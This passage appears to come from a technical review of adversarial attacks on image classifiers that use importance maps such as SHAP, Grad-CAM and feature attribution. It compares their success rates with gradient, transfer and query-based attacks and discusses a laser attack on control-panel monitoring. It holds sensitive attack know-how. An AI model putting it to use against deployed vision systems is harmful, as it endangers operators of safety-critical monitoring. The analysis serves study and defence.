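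If σ is 0.001, the strength is 50 and the threshold is 0.002. With h = 0.25, the attacker considers only pixels darker than 0.25 or brighter than 0.75. A pixel with brightness 0.9 and a SHAP value of 0.003 passes both tests, so it moves to 0.9 − 50 · 0.003 = 0.75. Under the recommended settings, the minimum step is 0.1 whatever σ is, because a pixel at the threshold moves by 2σ/(20σ) = 0.1.

### The formula does not match the description

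Now give the same pixel a SHAP value of −0.003, so that it counts against the class. According to the description, the attacker should push it towards 1. But the formula uses only the absolute value of φ, so the pixel moves to 0.75 again. Replacing |φ| with φ fixes this:

| Brightness | SHAP value | Published formula | Formula with signed φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.003 | 0.75 | 1 (1.05 before clipping) |
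| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.003 | 0.25 | 0 (−0.05 before clipping) |

If each pixel's SHAP value varies linearly with brightness and is zero at 0.4, moving the supporting pixel from 0.9 to 0.75 lowers its contribution from 0.003 to 0.0021. The published formula raises the opposing pixel's contribution from −0.003 to −0.0021, which exactly cancels that reduction. The signed version instead lowers the opposing pixel's contribution to −0.0036.

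Mollard and colleagues do not say which version they ran, but their results suggest it was the signed one. Their attack made one two-class model wrong 98% of the time. The published formula darkens influential bright pixels and brightens influential dark ones, which washes out the image. If that removed all the useful information, a two-class model should be wrong only about half the time on balanced classes.

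### Where the butterfly comes from

Mollard and colleagues explain the narrow part of the butterfly by saying that mid-range pixels have a fairly neutral effect in a well-fitted classifier. A simpler explanation is that SHAP values are calculated by comparison with a background. In a linear model, a pixel's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its brightness and its average brightness. Plotting SHAP values against brightness for many pixels gives rising and falling straight lines that cross near the average, forming a butterfly. Images of digits are mostly black, so their low crossing point also fits this explanation.

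A mid-grey pixel with a SHAP value near zero can therefore still be a good place to attack. For example, with mid-grey as the background, the toy classifier's three-pixel image (1, 0.5, 0) has SHAP values of 0, 0 and 1.5. The attack brightens pixel 3, which is the best single change, but it never changes pixel 2, even though the score's derivative with respect to pixel 2 is 2.

The linear case also shows that the signed attack moves pixels in the same direction as a gradient attack on the class score, which is against their weights. The attacker subtracts φ for a bright pixel, where it has the same sign as the weight, and adds φ for a dark pixel, where it has the opposite sign. Unlike the gradient attack, the signed attack uses SHAP to set a different step size for each pixel and leaves most pixels unchanged.

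### Results against FGSM

The four tests used ordinary networks without defences. The last two columns give the share of images that each attack made the network mislabel.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | SHAP attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces (cats, dogs, wild animals), 64 × 64 | 3 convolutional layers, 76,000 weights | 99.5% | 73% (ε = 50) | 52% (ε = 0.2) |
| Cats and dogs in varied settings, 160 × 160 | EfficientNetB7, over 66 million weights | 98% | 89% (ε = 80) | 98% (ε = 0.01) |
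| MNIST digits, 28 × 28 | 2 convolutional layers and a dense layer, 450,000 weights | 99% | 60% (ε = 1.5) | 34% (ε = 0.2) |
| Women's and men's faces, 64 × 64 | 3 convolutional layers, 76,000 weights | 97% | 98% (ε = 60) | 69% (ε = 0.2) |

The two ε columns are in different units. FGSM's ε is a change in brightness, while the SHAP attack's ε multiplies a SHAP value. Mollard and colleagues matched the attacks by eye, raising each ε until the changes were barely noticeable. On MNIST they could not hide the changes, so they tried to make both attacks slightly and about equally visible.

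Matching the perturbations by eye can favour either attack, depending on the measure of size. SHAP values average close to zero over thousands of pixels, so at the recommended strength the root-mean-square change over the whole image is at most about 0.05. FGSM with ε = 0.2 changes every pixel by 0.2 (apart from clipping), so its L2 size is at least four times as large. But a pixel with a SHAP value of 10σ would change by 0.5, well over FGSM's limit. Determining which attack had the larger budget would require the sizes of the actual perturbations.

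On the cat and dog images, FGSM did better than the SHAP attack while changing no pixel by more than 0.01. At its recommended settings, the SHAP attack changes every pixel it selects by at least ten times as much. The network tested on these images was the only large one of the four, so it was the most like the image classifiers people use today.

FGSM is a weak baseline. Mollard and colleagues cite a version that takes several small steps, but do not say how many. A success rate of 52% is low for an iterated attack that may change every pixel by a fifth of the brightness range on an undefended network. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), PGD with a limit of 0.02 succeeded on all 50 images tested on Inception v3. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that alters few pixels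 and also reached 100% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It needs no importance map at the start, because the optimisation finds a few groups of neighbouring pixels to change, and these groups then show which regions mattered to the network.

### Whether gradient masking explains the difference

Mollard and colleagues attribute FGSM's uneven results to gradient masking, where a model's gradients are too small, noisy or misleading to guide an attack. They report that FGSM sometimes raised the network's confidence in the right label. SHAP values do not depend on the loss function, so in their view the SHAP attack avoids the problem.

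They did not test this explanation by measuring the gradients or by trying a network known to mask them. Some masking is plausible, because when a network is very confident, softmax makes the gradient of the loss tiny, and a computer may round it to zero. But an attacker can get around that by using the logits, as with defensive distillation. The rise in confidence could also have happened because a large step can overshoot the region where the gradient was a good guide.

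Some methods of estimating SHAP values also use gradients. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its GradientExplainer averages the model's gradients over samples from a background dataset. Captum's similar tool, *GradientShap*, picks random points between the image and a random baseline, multiplies the gradient at each point by the difference between the image and the baseline, and averages the results. Both tools use gradients of the model's output, so they can avoid problems that come only from the loss. They also sample points away from the image, which helps if the gradient has levelled off at the image, as it has for pixel 1 of the toy image. Averaging will not help if the output's gradients are useless everywhere.

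An estimator that uses only the model's outputs, such as KernelSHAP, would escape gradient masking completely. Mollard and colleagues do not name the estimator they used. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the network's outputs for many random subsets of the image's pixels. A 160 × 160 colour image has 76,800 channel values, and fitting a weight for each without further assumptions takes at least 76,800 runs of the network. The 500 images in their plot would need over 38 million runs of EfficientNetB7, so a gradient-based or similar shortcut seems more likely.

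A better gradient attack can also counter masking without using SHAP. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) presents a guided version of PGD that works much better than plain PGD on models with gradient masking. After a failed PGD attack, the network's attention map still looked much like the clean image's map, whereas after the guided attack the attention was scattered. So even if masking did hold FGSM back, the SHAP attack's higher success rate would not show that an attacker needs SHAP values.

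### What SHAP values cost on images

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) published timings for a ResNet-50 network on one graphics processor that show the need for shortcuts. They made KernelSHAP's computation much easier by scoring only 196 square regions per image instead of single pixels. The table gives the time to explain 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The last column shows how fast accuracy fell when they removed the regions that each method ranked highest, with lower numbers meaning a faster fall.

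| Method | Minutes for 1,000 images | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 196 regions | 1,090 | 0.68 |
| DeepSHAP | 6.0 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| FastSHAP, once trained | 0.04 | 0.51 |

KernelSHAP took more than a minute per image. DeepSHAP, an approximation designed for neural networks, took about a third of a second, and Grad-CAM took a fiftieth of a second. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict SHAP values in one pass, but the training took two and a half hours on Imagenette and nearly twelve hours on CIFAR-10.

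Jethani and colleagues found that the two standard SHAP estimators were worse than Grad-CAM at finding regions whose removal worsens the classifier's predictions, even though Grad-CAM is at least 20 times faster. The same was true on CIFAR-10. Removing a region changes an image much more than an adversarial perturbation does, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks. True Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images of this size, so the researchers could not check how far each estimate was from the true values.

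Mollard and colleagues acknowledge how much computation the attack needs and add that the attacker must have enough images to serve as a background. They expect both requirements to limit the attack's use on large numbers of high-resolution images.

### Importance maps as masks for PGD

An importance map can also serve as a mask that confines an existing attack to part of the image. A mask, like a pixel ranking, can't strengthen the best possible attack under an L-infinity limit, because an attacker without a mask can make the same changes. In the toy image, the loss derivatives are 0, −0.80 and 1.20. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker can raise the loss by about 0.20 by changing pixels 2 and 3, but by only 0.12 if a mask restricts the attack to pixel 3.

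If the limit applies to the sum of all changes (the L1 size), concentrating the change is more effective. With a total change of 0.2, an even split between pixels 2 and 3 produces a gain of 0.20, while applying it all to pixel 3 produces a gain of 0.24.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, used a soft mask to make PGD's changes smaller. Their map is a sharper relative of Grad-CAM. It keeps a separate gradient for each position instead of one average per feature map, and combines the results from several enlarged copies of the image. The attacker then looks for a perturbation p that minimises

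J(x + p, t) + 50 · ‖p ⊙ (1 − M)‖

Here J is the loss for the target t, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image. M is the importance map, scaled from 0 to 1, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Changes are not penalised where M is 1 and are heavily penalised where it is 0.

On the ImageNet validation images, this reduced the size of the perturbation by 56.5% on average, while ResNet-50 still gave the wrong label with 99.99% confidence. Jalwana and colleagues also show examples in which the changes are harder to see. But ordinary PGD does not minimise its changes within its budget, so almost any penalty on size could have shrunk them. The researchers did not run the attack with a random or uniform map, which would have shown how much of the reduction came from locating the important pixels.

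Results with simple masks suggest that an attack can achieve part of the reduction in perturbation size without an importance map. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) confined an iterated attack to a centre square, an outer frame or random pixels. For six pairs of networks, they compared adversarial examples that also fooled the second network. With a centre square covering about 17% of the image, the average L2 size of the perturbation fell in all six pairs, by between 6% and 48%. With the same number of random pixels, or with a frame, it fell in only two. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a centre square works as a crude importance map. The averages cover only the attacks that still worked with the mask, which probably makes the reductions look larger than they are.

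However, the mask can also lead to larger changes to individual pixels. The average L-infinity size rose in all six pairs with the centre square, in one case from 0.02 to 0.09. A mask can therefore increase a perturbation's size by one measure while reducing it by another.

Reddy and Gujral measured what happens to the success rate. They confined three attacks to a central area of decreasing size:

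| Share of pixels the attacker may change | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82% | 76% |
| 75% | 100% | 88% | 72% |
| 50% | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| 25% | 36% | 72% | 22% |

For FGSM, success meant cutting the network's confidence by at least half, so that column isn't comparable with the others. With 50 images, a difference of a few percentage points means little. The fall in PGD's success is much too large to be due to chance. It fits the argument about L-infinity limits, since PGD could not change the remaining pixels by more than 0.02 to make up for the lost ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such cap, and its success fell less.

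PGD also needed about 24 times as many steps with the smallest mask. The average change per pixel across the whole image fell by 70%. It would have fallen by 75% if the attack had changed each permitted pixel by the same amount as before, because three-quarters of the pixels no longer change. PGD's images were only about 0.1% closer to the originals on a standard measure of structural similarity.

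### A test with matched budgets

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, gave attacks with and without an importance map the same budget. Their map was the absolute gradient of the true class's logit, not SHAP values. The average change per channel value could be at most 4/255, and no single value could change by more than about 12/255. The per-value cap prevents the attacker from putting the whole budget on a few pixels, so the attacker has to decide how to distribute it.

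The map changes only the attacker's objective. Shirian and Vadaei scale it so that its average is 1, and add a reward proportional to

Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

where δᵢ is the change to value i. Changing a pixel of above-average importance earns a reward, and changing one of below-average importance costs something, but every pixel remains available. They tested this on ten networks trained to withstand adversarial examples. The guided attack beat the best of three ordinary gradient attacks on all ten, by between 2.5 and 17.7 percentage points. It put 19–30% of its total change into the most important tenth of the image, compared with about 11% for the others.

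They also ran the control that was missing from the CAMERAS experiment. These are the success rates on one network for each image collection:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Randomly shuffled map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| True map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map, which has no information about which pixels matter, provided between 31% and 43% of the gain. On CIFAR-10, even a map that highlighted the least important pixels was better than no map. This is probably because ordinary attacks of this kind move every pixel by the same step, which spreads a shared budget almost evenly, and any uneven map breaks up that pattern. The rest of the gain comes from information about where the important pixels are.

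On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6% with a moderate reward for following the importance map and fell to 14.7% with a strong one, although the change kept shifting towards the important pixels. The guided perturbations were also more visible. The largest change to any pixel value on CIFAR-10 averaged 16.8/255, compared with 10.8/255 to 11.9/255 for the other attacks, and the images were less similar to the originals.

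L1-APGD, an attack designed for L1 budgets that adjusts how many values it changes at each step, uses no map but did much better than the guided attack. Under the same limits, it succeeded on 33% of images on a CIFAR-10 network, 49% on a CIFAR-100 network and 69% on an ImageNet network, compared with 18%, 33% and 36% for the guided attack. Shirian and Vadaei therefore present the map as an improvement to general-purpose attacks and do not claim to have the strongest attack. They did not add the map to L1-APGD, so it is unknown whether the map would improve it.

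### A Grad-CAM attack against purification

*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests a Grad-CAM-guided attack against purification, a defence that adds noise to an input and then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial change. The attack uses the same kind of generator, a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps, and mixes in adversarial changes during some of those steps. A Grad-CAM map for a randomly chosen wrong class marks the parts of the green and blue channels to leave alone, and the generator's own attention map does the same for the red channel.

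On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per value, the purified classifier labelled 65.1% of the attacked images correctly. The figure for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 70.6%, but Roy and colleagues took it from an earlier paper, so the images and settings may differ. They also did not repeat the test without Grad-CAM, so any difference could be due to the map or the diffusion model.

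The attack was clearly weaker than PGD against undefended ImageNet classifiers whose weights it could use. It succeeded on 69% of images for ResNet, 50% for GoogLeNet, 73% for MobileNet and 95% for VGG. PGD, which uses no importance map, succeeded on 100% for all four. Roy and colleagues suspect the protected regions keep enough of the original content for the classifier to recognise.

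## Experiments in which the attacker cannot see inside the target

An attacker who cannot read the target's weights cannot compute its derivatives, which most importance scores need. The attacker can instead compute the scores on a substitute network and transfer the attack, estimate importance by sending the target altered images and observing its outputs, or read explanations that the target's operator publishes. The transfer attacks did well in the papers that introduced them, but two of the best known barely beat a simple baseline on a common benchmark in 2026.

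### Why attacks tuned to one network fail on another

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. These are the success rates of three attacks that use no importance map:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
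| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM (ten steps with momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |

I-FGSM is PGD without the random start. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them. Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on the other three networks. The extra steps overfit by exploiting details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. MI-FGSM reduces this overfitting by adding each new gradient to a running total and following the sign of the total, so recurring directions count for more than those that appear once.

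*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains why attacks overfit to the network they were made on. During training, a network learns to use any signal that raises its accuracy, including faint noise in the images, so it picks up "noisy" features of its own as well as features of the object. An attack on the output can succeed by disturbing either kind, but if it disturbs mostly the noisy ones, it fails on a network that never learned them. The paper proposes finding and attacking the internal features that belong to the object, which other networks probably use too.

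### The Feature Importance-aware Attack, step by step

Their attack, known as FIA, works on the features in one middle layer of the substitute network:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and black out a random 30% of the pixels in each.
2. For each copy, compute the derivative of the true class's logit with respect to every feature in the chosen layer.
3. Add up the 30 results and divide by their overall L2 size. This gives a weight Δᵢ for each feature i.
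4. Change the pixels to make the weighted sum of the features as small as possible.

The loss in the last step is

L(x′) = Σ Δᵢ · fᵢ(x′)

where fᵢ(x′) is the value of feature i for the altered image. The weights stay fixed while the attacker minimises the loss with the momentum method, in ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. No pixel value may change by more than 16 levels.

Dropping pixels destroys fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture. Derivatives that depend on the object should therefore be similar in all 30 copies and add up, while those that depend on fine detail should vary from copy to copy and largely cancel. Unlike Grad-CAM, FIA keeps a separate weight for every position, and it keeps the negative weights, because strengthening a feature that counts against the true class also helps the attacker.

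### An example with three features

Suppose the layer has three features and the attacker uses three masked copies. Feature 1 responds to a dog's ear, feature 2 to a texture that only this network uses, and feature 3 to a pattern typical of cats. The true class is "dog".

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, copy 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Derivative, copy 2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
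| Derivative, copy 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Weight (sum divided by 3) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Value in the clean image | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The sums are divided by their L2 norm, √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3. Features 1 and 2 look equally important in copy 1 alone, but feature 2 has zero weight after summing, so the attacker gains nothing by disturbing it.

The loss for the clean image is 0.8 · 5 − 0.6 · 1 = 3.4. If the attacker finds pixel changes that lower feature 1 to 2 and raise feature 3 to 4, the loss falls to 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8. The network then has less evidence for a dog and more for a cat.

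An older feature attack, NRDM, only maximises the distance between the old and new feature values. Raising feature 1 from 5 to 8 would therefore count as much as lowering it by the same amount, even though raising it strengthens the evidence for "dog".

### What FIA achieved in 2021

Wang, Guo and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 attack competition. They built the attacks on four networks in turn and tried them on seven ordinary networks and five defended ones. These are some of the results with Inception-v3 as the substitute:

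| Target | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 itself | 100% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.6% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.7% | 31.8% | 64.9% |
| VGG-16 | 38.6% | 38.5% | 71.4% |

FIA succeeded twice as often as the momentum baseline on Inception-v4, but slightly less often on the substitute model. NRDM, which attacks features without weighting them, helped on Inception-v4 but made almost no difference on ResNet-152 and VGG-16.

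The choice of substitute mattered too. With VGG-16 as the substitute, the baseline reached 81.1% on Inception-v4 and FIA reached 95.6%. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that smaller networks make better substitutes because larger ones make it easier for the attack to settle on a solution that works only on them.

An ablation compared FIA's weights, which sum derivatives from masked copies of the image, with plain derivatives from the clean image and with no weights. FIA's weights did best by a wide margin on every target, so the gain does not come merely from moving the attack to a middle layer.

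The five defended networks were trained with adversarial training methods from 2017 and 2018, which add adversarial examples to the training images. FIA fooled them in 23.5% to 54.9% of cases when the attacker built the examples on Inception-v3, compared with 7.8% to 22.9% for the momentum baseline. A combination of three techniques that use no importance scores did better than FIA on two of the five. FIA's success rate rose to between 75.8% and 90.9% when the attacker built the examples on four networks at once. These results show that the defences were weak against attackers who cannot see inside the target, but they are little evidence of how well networks trained with later methods would withstand such attacks.

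The attacker in these experiments also had some help that an outsider would lack. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose the layer by comparing success rates, and dropped 30% of the pixels for ordinary targets but only 10% for defended ones. A real attacker may not be able to try several layers on the target or know whether it has a defence.

### Neuron attribution

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* that FIA's derivatives suffer from saturation, where a feature can contribute a great deal to the output and yet have a derivative near zero, like pixel 1 of the toy image in the first section. FIA's masked copies reduce the problem, but they still contain most of the image's pixels and may lie in the same flat region.

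Their attack, NAA, applies the idea of integrated gradients to internal features. The attacker fades the image in from black in n steps. At step m, let a be the derivative of the output with respect to feature j, and b the rate at which feature j itself is growing. The feature's contribution is the average of the products:

Aⱼ ≈ (1/n) · (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ)

With enough steps, the contributions of all features in a layer add up to the output, provided that the output for a black image is close to zero. But computing b separately for every feature would take nearly a million gradient computations per step. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that a and b do not vary together along the path. The average of the products is then the product of the averages, and the average of b is simply the feature's total growth:

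Aⱼ ≈ (average of a) · (yⱼ − yⱼ′)

where yⱼ is the feature's value for the image and yⱼ′ its value for a black picture. This takes one gradient computation per step.

Saturation is one of the things that can break this assumption. For example, the output might respond to the feature in the first of two steps but not in the second, so that a is 2 and then 0. If the feature grows evenly, with b equal to 2 in both steps, the exact contribution and the shortcut are both 2. If the feature grows mostly in the second step, with b equal to 1 and then 3, the exact contribution is 1 but the shortcut still gives 2.

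NAA then lowers the layer's total contribution, with a setting that balances weakening helpful features against strengthening harmful ones. When the attack images were made on Inception-v3, NAA's success rate was 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points higher than FIA's on three ordinary networks and 8.2 to 14.4 points higher on the five defended ones. On one defended network, an ensemble-trained Inception-v3, NAA succeeded 50.5% of the time and FIA 36.1%.

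However, FIA's own paper reports 43.9% for the same pair of networks, which would cut NAA's lead by more than half. Zhang and colleagues got lower figures for FIA than its own paper did on all five defended networks with this substitute, and higher figures on four of the five with another. Differences in settings can evidently affect the results as much as the choice between the two importance scores.

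### What vision transformers require

Importance scores from a convolutional network poorly predict which parts of an image a transformer uses. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the regions that Grad-CAM marked as important for ResNet-18 with random noise. As the masked area grew, accuracy fell by up to 30% for other convolutional networks but by less than 10% for transformers. The transformers could still recognise most of the objects from the regions that Grad-CAM had not marked.

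The NAMEA attack uses both transformers and convolutional networks as substitutes for the target. It computes one gradient in the ordinary way and a second after covering the regions important to the current substitute with noise. Inside those regions it uses only the ordinary gradient, and elsewhere it uses the sum of the two. On nine transformers, NAMEA succeeded on an average of 46.7% of images, compared with 32.9% for the best of six other attacks that combine several substitutes. On eight convolutional networks, the averages were 51.0% and 42.3%. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from using the less important regions, because NAMEA also rescales the gradients inside each substitute.

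Another approach is to build the attack on a transformer and change how gradients pass through it. Token Gradient Regularization, for example, shrinks the gradients at each layer and removes the most extreme ones. In the tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, it used ViT as the substitute and fooled Swin, another transformer, with 75.1% of images and ResNet-50 with 57.9%. They did not list a plain momentum attack built on ViT, so it isn't clear how much of this success comes from changing the gradients and how much from using a transformer as the substitute.

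### The TransferAttack benchmark

Papers on transfer attacks use different substitutes, targets and settings, and often compare a new method with weak rivals. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore ran more than 100 attacks in a common framework, TransferAttack. They used 1,000 images, a limit of 16/255 per pixel value and, for attacks without a chosen target label, ten steps. ResNet-50 was the usual substitute. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences:

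- AT, a network with adversarial training
- HGD, a network that removes noise from the image before classification
- RS, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote
- NRP, another network trained to clean images
- DiffPure, which purifies the image with a diffusion model

The table gives success rates for the momentum baseline and six attacks on internal features. The first two columns are averages over the three convolutional networks and the four transformers.

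| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| FIA | 59.1% | 24.7% | 41.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% | 58.4% | 12.1% |
| NAA | 52.8% | 31.2% | 40.3% | 25.8% | 28.0% | 52.7% | 12.6% |
| DANAA | 79.6% | 41.3% | 43.4% | 51.4% | 31.0% | 71.8% | 17.6% |
| RPA | 82.7% | 52.2% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 70.8% | 23.6% |
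| P2FA | 93.2% | 69.5% | 43.9% | 66.3% | 32.2% | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% | 44.6% | 78.0% | 33.0% | 79.7% | 26.0% |

FIA's large lead over the baseline in 2021 has mostly disappeared. On Inception-v3, FIA succeeded on 40.2% of images and the baseline on 37.4%. In the original experiments, which used ResNet-152 as the substitute, the rates for the same target were 85.3% and 57.2%. FIA did worse than the baseline on two of the transformers and against NRP and DiffPure. NAA succeeded on only 84.7% of images against ResNet-50, the network used to create them, although the original paper reports about 98% for a similar network. This suggests that the layer or other settings were poorly suited to ResNet-50, and that both methods need tuning for each substitute.

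Later attacks show that the importance estimate can still be improved a great deal. RPA keeps FIA's approach but masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels, and its success rate on ViT was 35.9%, compared with 12.6% for FIA. DANAA replaces NAA's straight path from the black picture to the image with a curved one. P2FA repeatedly alters the important features directly, then looks for pixels that produce the altered features. BFA recomputes the weights from images made during the attack to weaken features that matter only to the substitute and strengthen those that other networks use.

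Attacks that use no map of important features can do as well or better. VMI-FGSM, which steadies the momentum method by sampling gradients around the current image, beat FIA on every target except VGG-16. OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and randomly disturbed copies, averaged 98.7% on the convolutional networks and 94.8% on the transformers. It also reached 88.9% on DiffPure, compared with 26.0% for BFA. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against comparing attacks of different types too directly, since an attacker can combine them, and note that many recent attacks owe their success to far more computation.

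A more closely matched comparison does favour importance scores. MIG, which replaces the ordinary gradients in the momentum attack with integrated gradients, raised the success rate from 57.9% to 69.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 24.8% on ViT, but it needs several gradient computations per step. An attack that tries to change the substitute's Grad-CAM map succeeded on only about 36% of images on VGG-16, well below the baseline.

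### The success rates include clean errors

The benchmark also counts images that the target mislabels even without an attack as successes, and the results for the adversarially trained network (AT) suggest that there are many of these. I-FGSM succeeded on 7.5% of images against the undefended ViT but appears to succeed on 39.7% against AT, where almost every weak attack scores close to 40%.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, help separate the effect of an attack from the model's ordinary mistakes, because an ordinary mistake rarely matches the attacker's chosen label. All but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark succeeded on at most 0.3% of images on AT. AT mislabels nearly 40% of clean images, which most likely explains the success of untargeted attacks on it. The low targeted rates don't prove this, because targeted attacks are harder in any case.

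If the clean error rate is 38% and no attack corrects a mistake by accident, FIA's 41.1% means that it changed the label of 5% of the correctly labelled images (3.1 of every 62). The same correction turns BFA's 44.6% into 11% and OPS's 60.9% into 37%.

The ranking of attacks within a column stays the same, but comparisons between defences can reverse. Against MI-FGSM, AT looks more than twice as vulnerable as HGD (40.6% versus 17.9%), although the attack probably added very few errors to those AT makes without it. Against BFA, AT holds up much better than HGD (44.6% versus 78.0%). The smoothed network's figures also do not fall below about 26%. All these attacks are fixed, so the figures do not show how the defences would fare against adaptive ones.

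### Aiming for a particular label

Importance weights can also guide a transfer attack towards a chosen class. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, start with an ordinary targeted attack and then refine it for a few steps on internal features. They compute FIA-style weights for the target class and subtract a fifth of the weights for the original class:

Δ = Δ(target) − 0.2 · Δ(original)

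Maximising the weighted features strengthens the evidence for the target class and weakens the evidence for the original class. An earlier method, FFT, uses the final image from this refinement. Zeng and colleagues average the images produced during refinement, on the theory that the refinement circles the edge of a region where attacks transfer well and that the average lies nearer the centre. They also mask patches instead of single pixels.

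When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on VGG-16, FFT raised the success rate of an attack on the ordinary training loss from 30.5% to 49.3%, and averaging raised it to 60.2%. The gains were much smaller for a stronger starting attack that raises the target's logit, which succeeded 61.9% of the time on its own, 64.1% with FFT and 69.3% with averaging. For some pairs of networks, almost all attacks still failed. The best averaged attack from VGG-16 to Inception-v3 succeeded 2.2% of the time.

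In the TransferAttack benchmark, FFT did worse than the plain logit attack on all seven undefended targets. BFA, the leading feature attack when any wrong label counts as success, produced the attacker's chosen label on those targets in at most 5.8% of cases.

### Finding important pixels by asking the target

An attacker who can send images to the target does not need a substitute model. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) began by changing pixels at random and checking the label. On small images, strongly altering a single random pixel often changed the label after a few tries. On large images, they had to alter about 50 pixels at once. The new values could fall outside the range allowed in a real image, so they developed a local search that picks pixels more carefully.

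*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a library of attacks, describes one in which the attacker sets individual pixels to extreme values and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. The attacker keeps the changes to the pixels with the largest effect, then tests pixels near them, and repeats this until the predicted label changes. On ImageNet photographs, the attack altered about 0.5% of the pixels on average, or roughly 250 in a 224 × 224 image.

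Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say that the search implicitly approximates the gradient, and they compare the pixels it chooses to those in a saliency map. The two sets of pixels can differ when the test values are extreme. In the toy image, blacking out pixel 1 removes the whole score for class A, so the search would rank that pixel among the most important even though the score's derivative with respect to it is zero.

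The attacker must see the probability the target assigns to the correct class, not just the predicted label, and each tested change takes one query. Testing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image once in black and once in white would take more than 100,000 queries, so the search stays near pixels that have already proved useful. The target's operator can make the attack harder by withholding probabilities or limiting queries.

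Importance scores from a substitute model can reduce the number of queries even if the target outputs only labels. The Boundary Attack starts from an image with the attacker's chosen label and moves it gradually towards the original while keeping that label. The starting image is usually a complete photograph of the chosen class, but *Copy and Paste* (2019) describes one made from only the salient regions of such a photograph. With Inception-v3 as the target and Inception-ResNet supplying the saliency maps, this change reduced the median number of queries from 5,485 to 1,541, and further changes to the attack reduced it to 1,028. Both networks belong to the same family. The saving could be smaller with a less similar pair, such as a transformer and a convolutional network, which use images differently.

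### Reading explanations that the operator publishes

An operator may disclose importance scores deliberately. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, notes that the EU's AI Act requires transparency for high-risk systems such as energy networks. Companies that install explanation tools to satisfy auditors may also expose the explanations to contractors and other outsiders.

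Sánchez Collado tested an attack that pointed a laser at industrial control panels. A camera watched each panel, and a small convolutional network classified its state as normal or failed. The network had made no errors on held-out images. The attacker computed a Grad-CAM map of the panel and targeted the point with the highest value. A motorised mount steered the laser there by tracking its red or green dot in the camera image. A red dot was meant to fake an alarm, and a green one to hide a real failure.

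The attack achieved both aims on all three devices, two Siemens controllers and a control system for power plants, with the room lights on and off. However, a brute-force sweep of the laser across the panel did too. The results record only whether an attack succeeded and omit how long the aiming took, so they show no advantage from the explanation. The explanation may not have been needed, because the status lights are obviously the informative part of a status panel. Sánchez Collado notes that a deployed system might not provide explanation maps.

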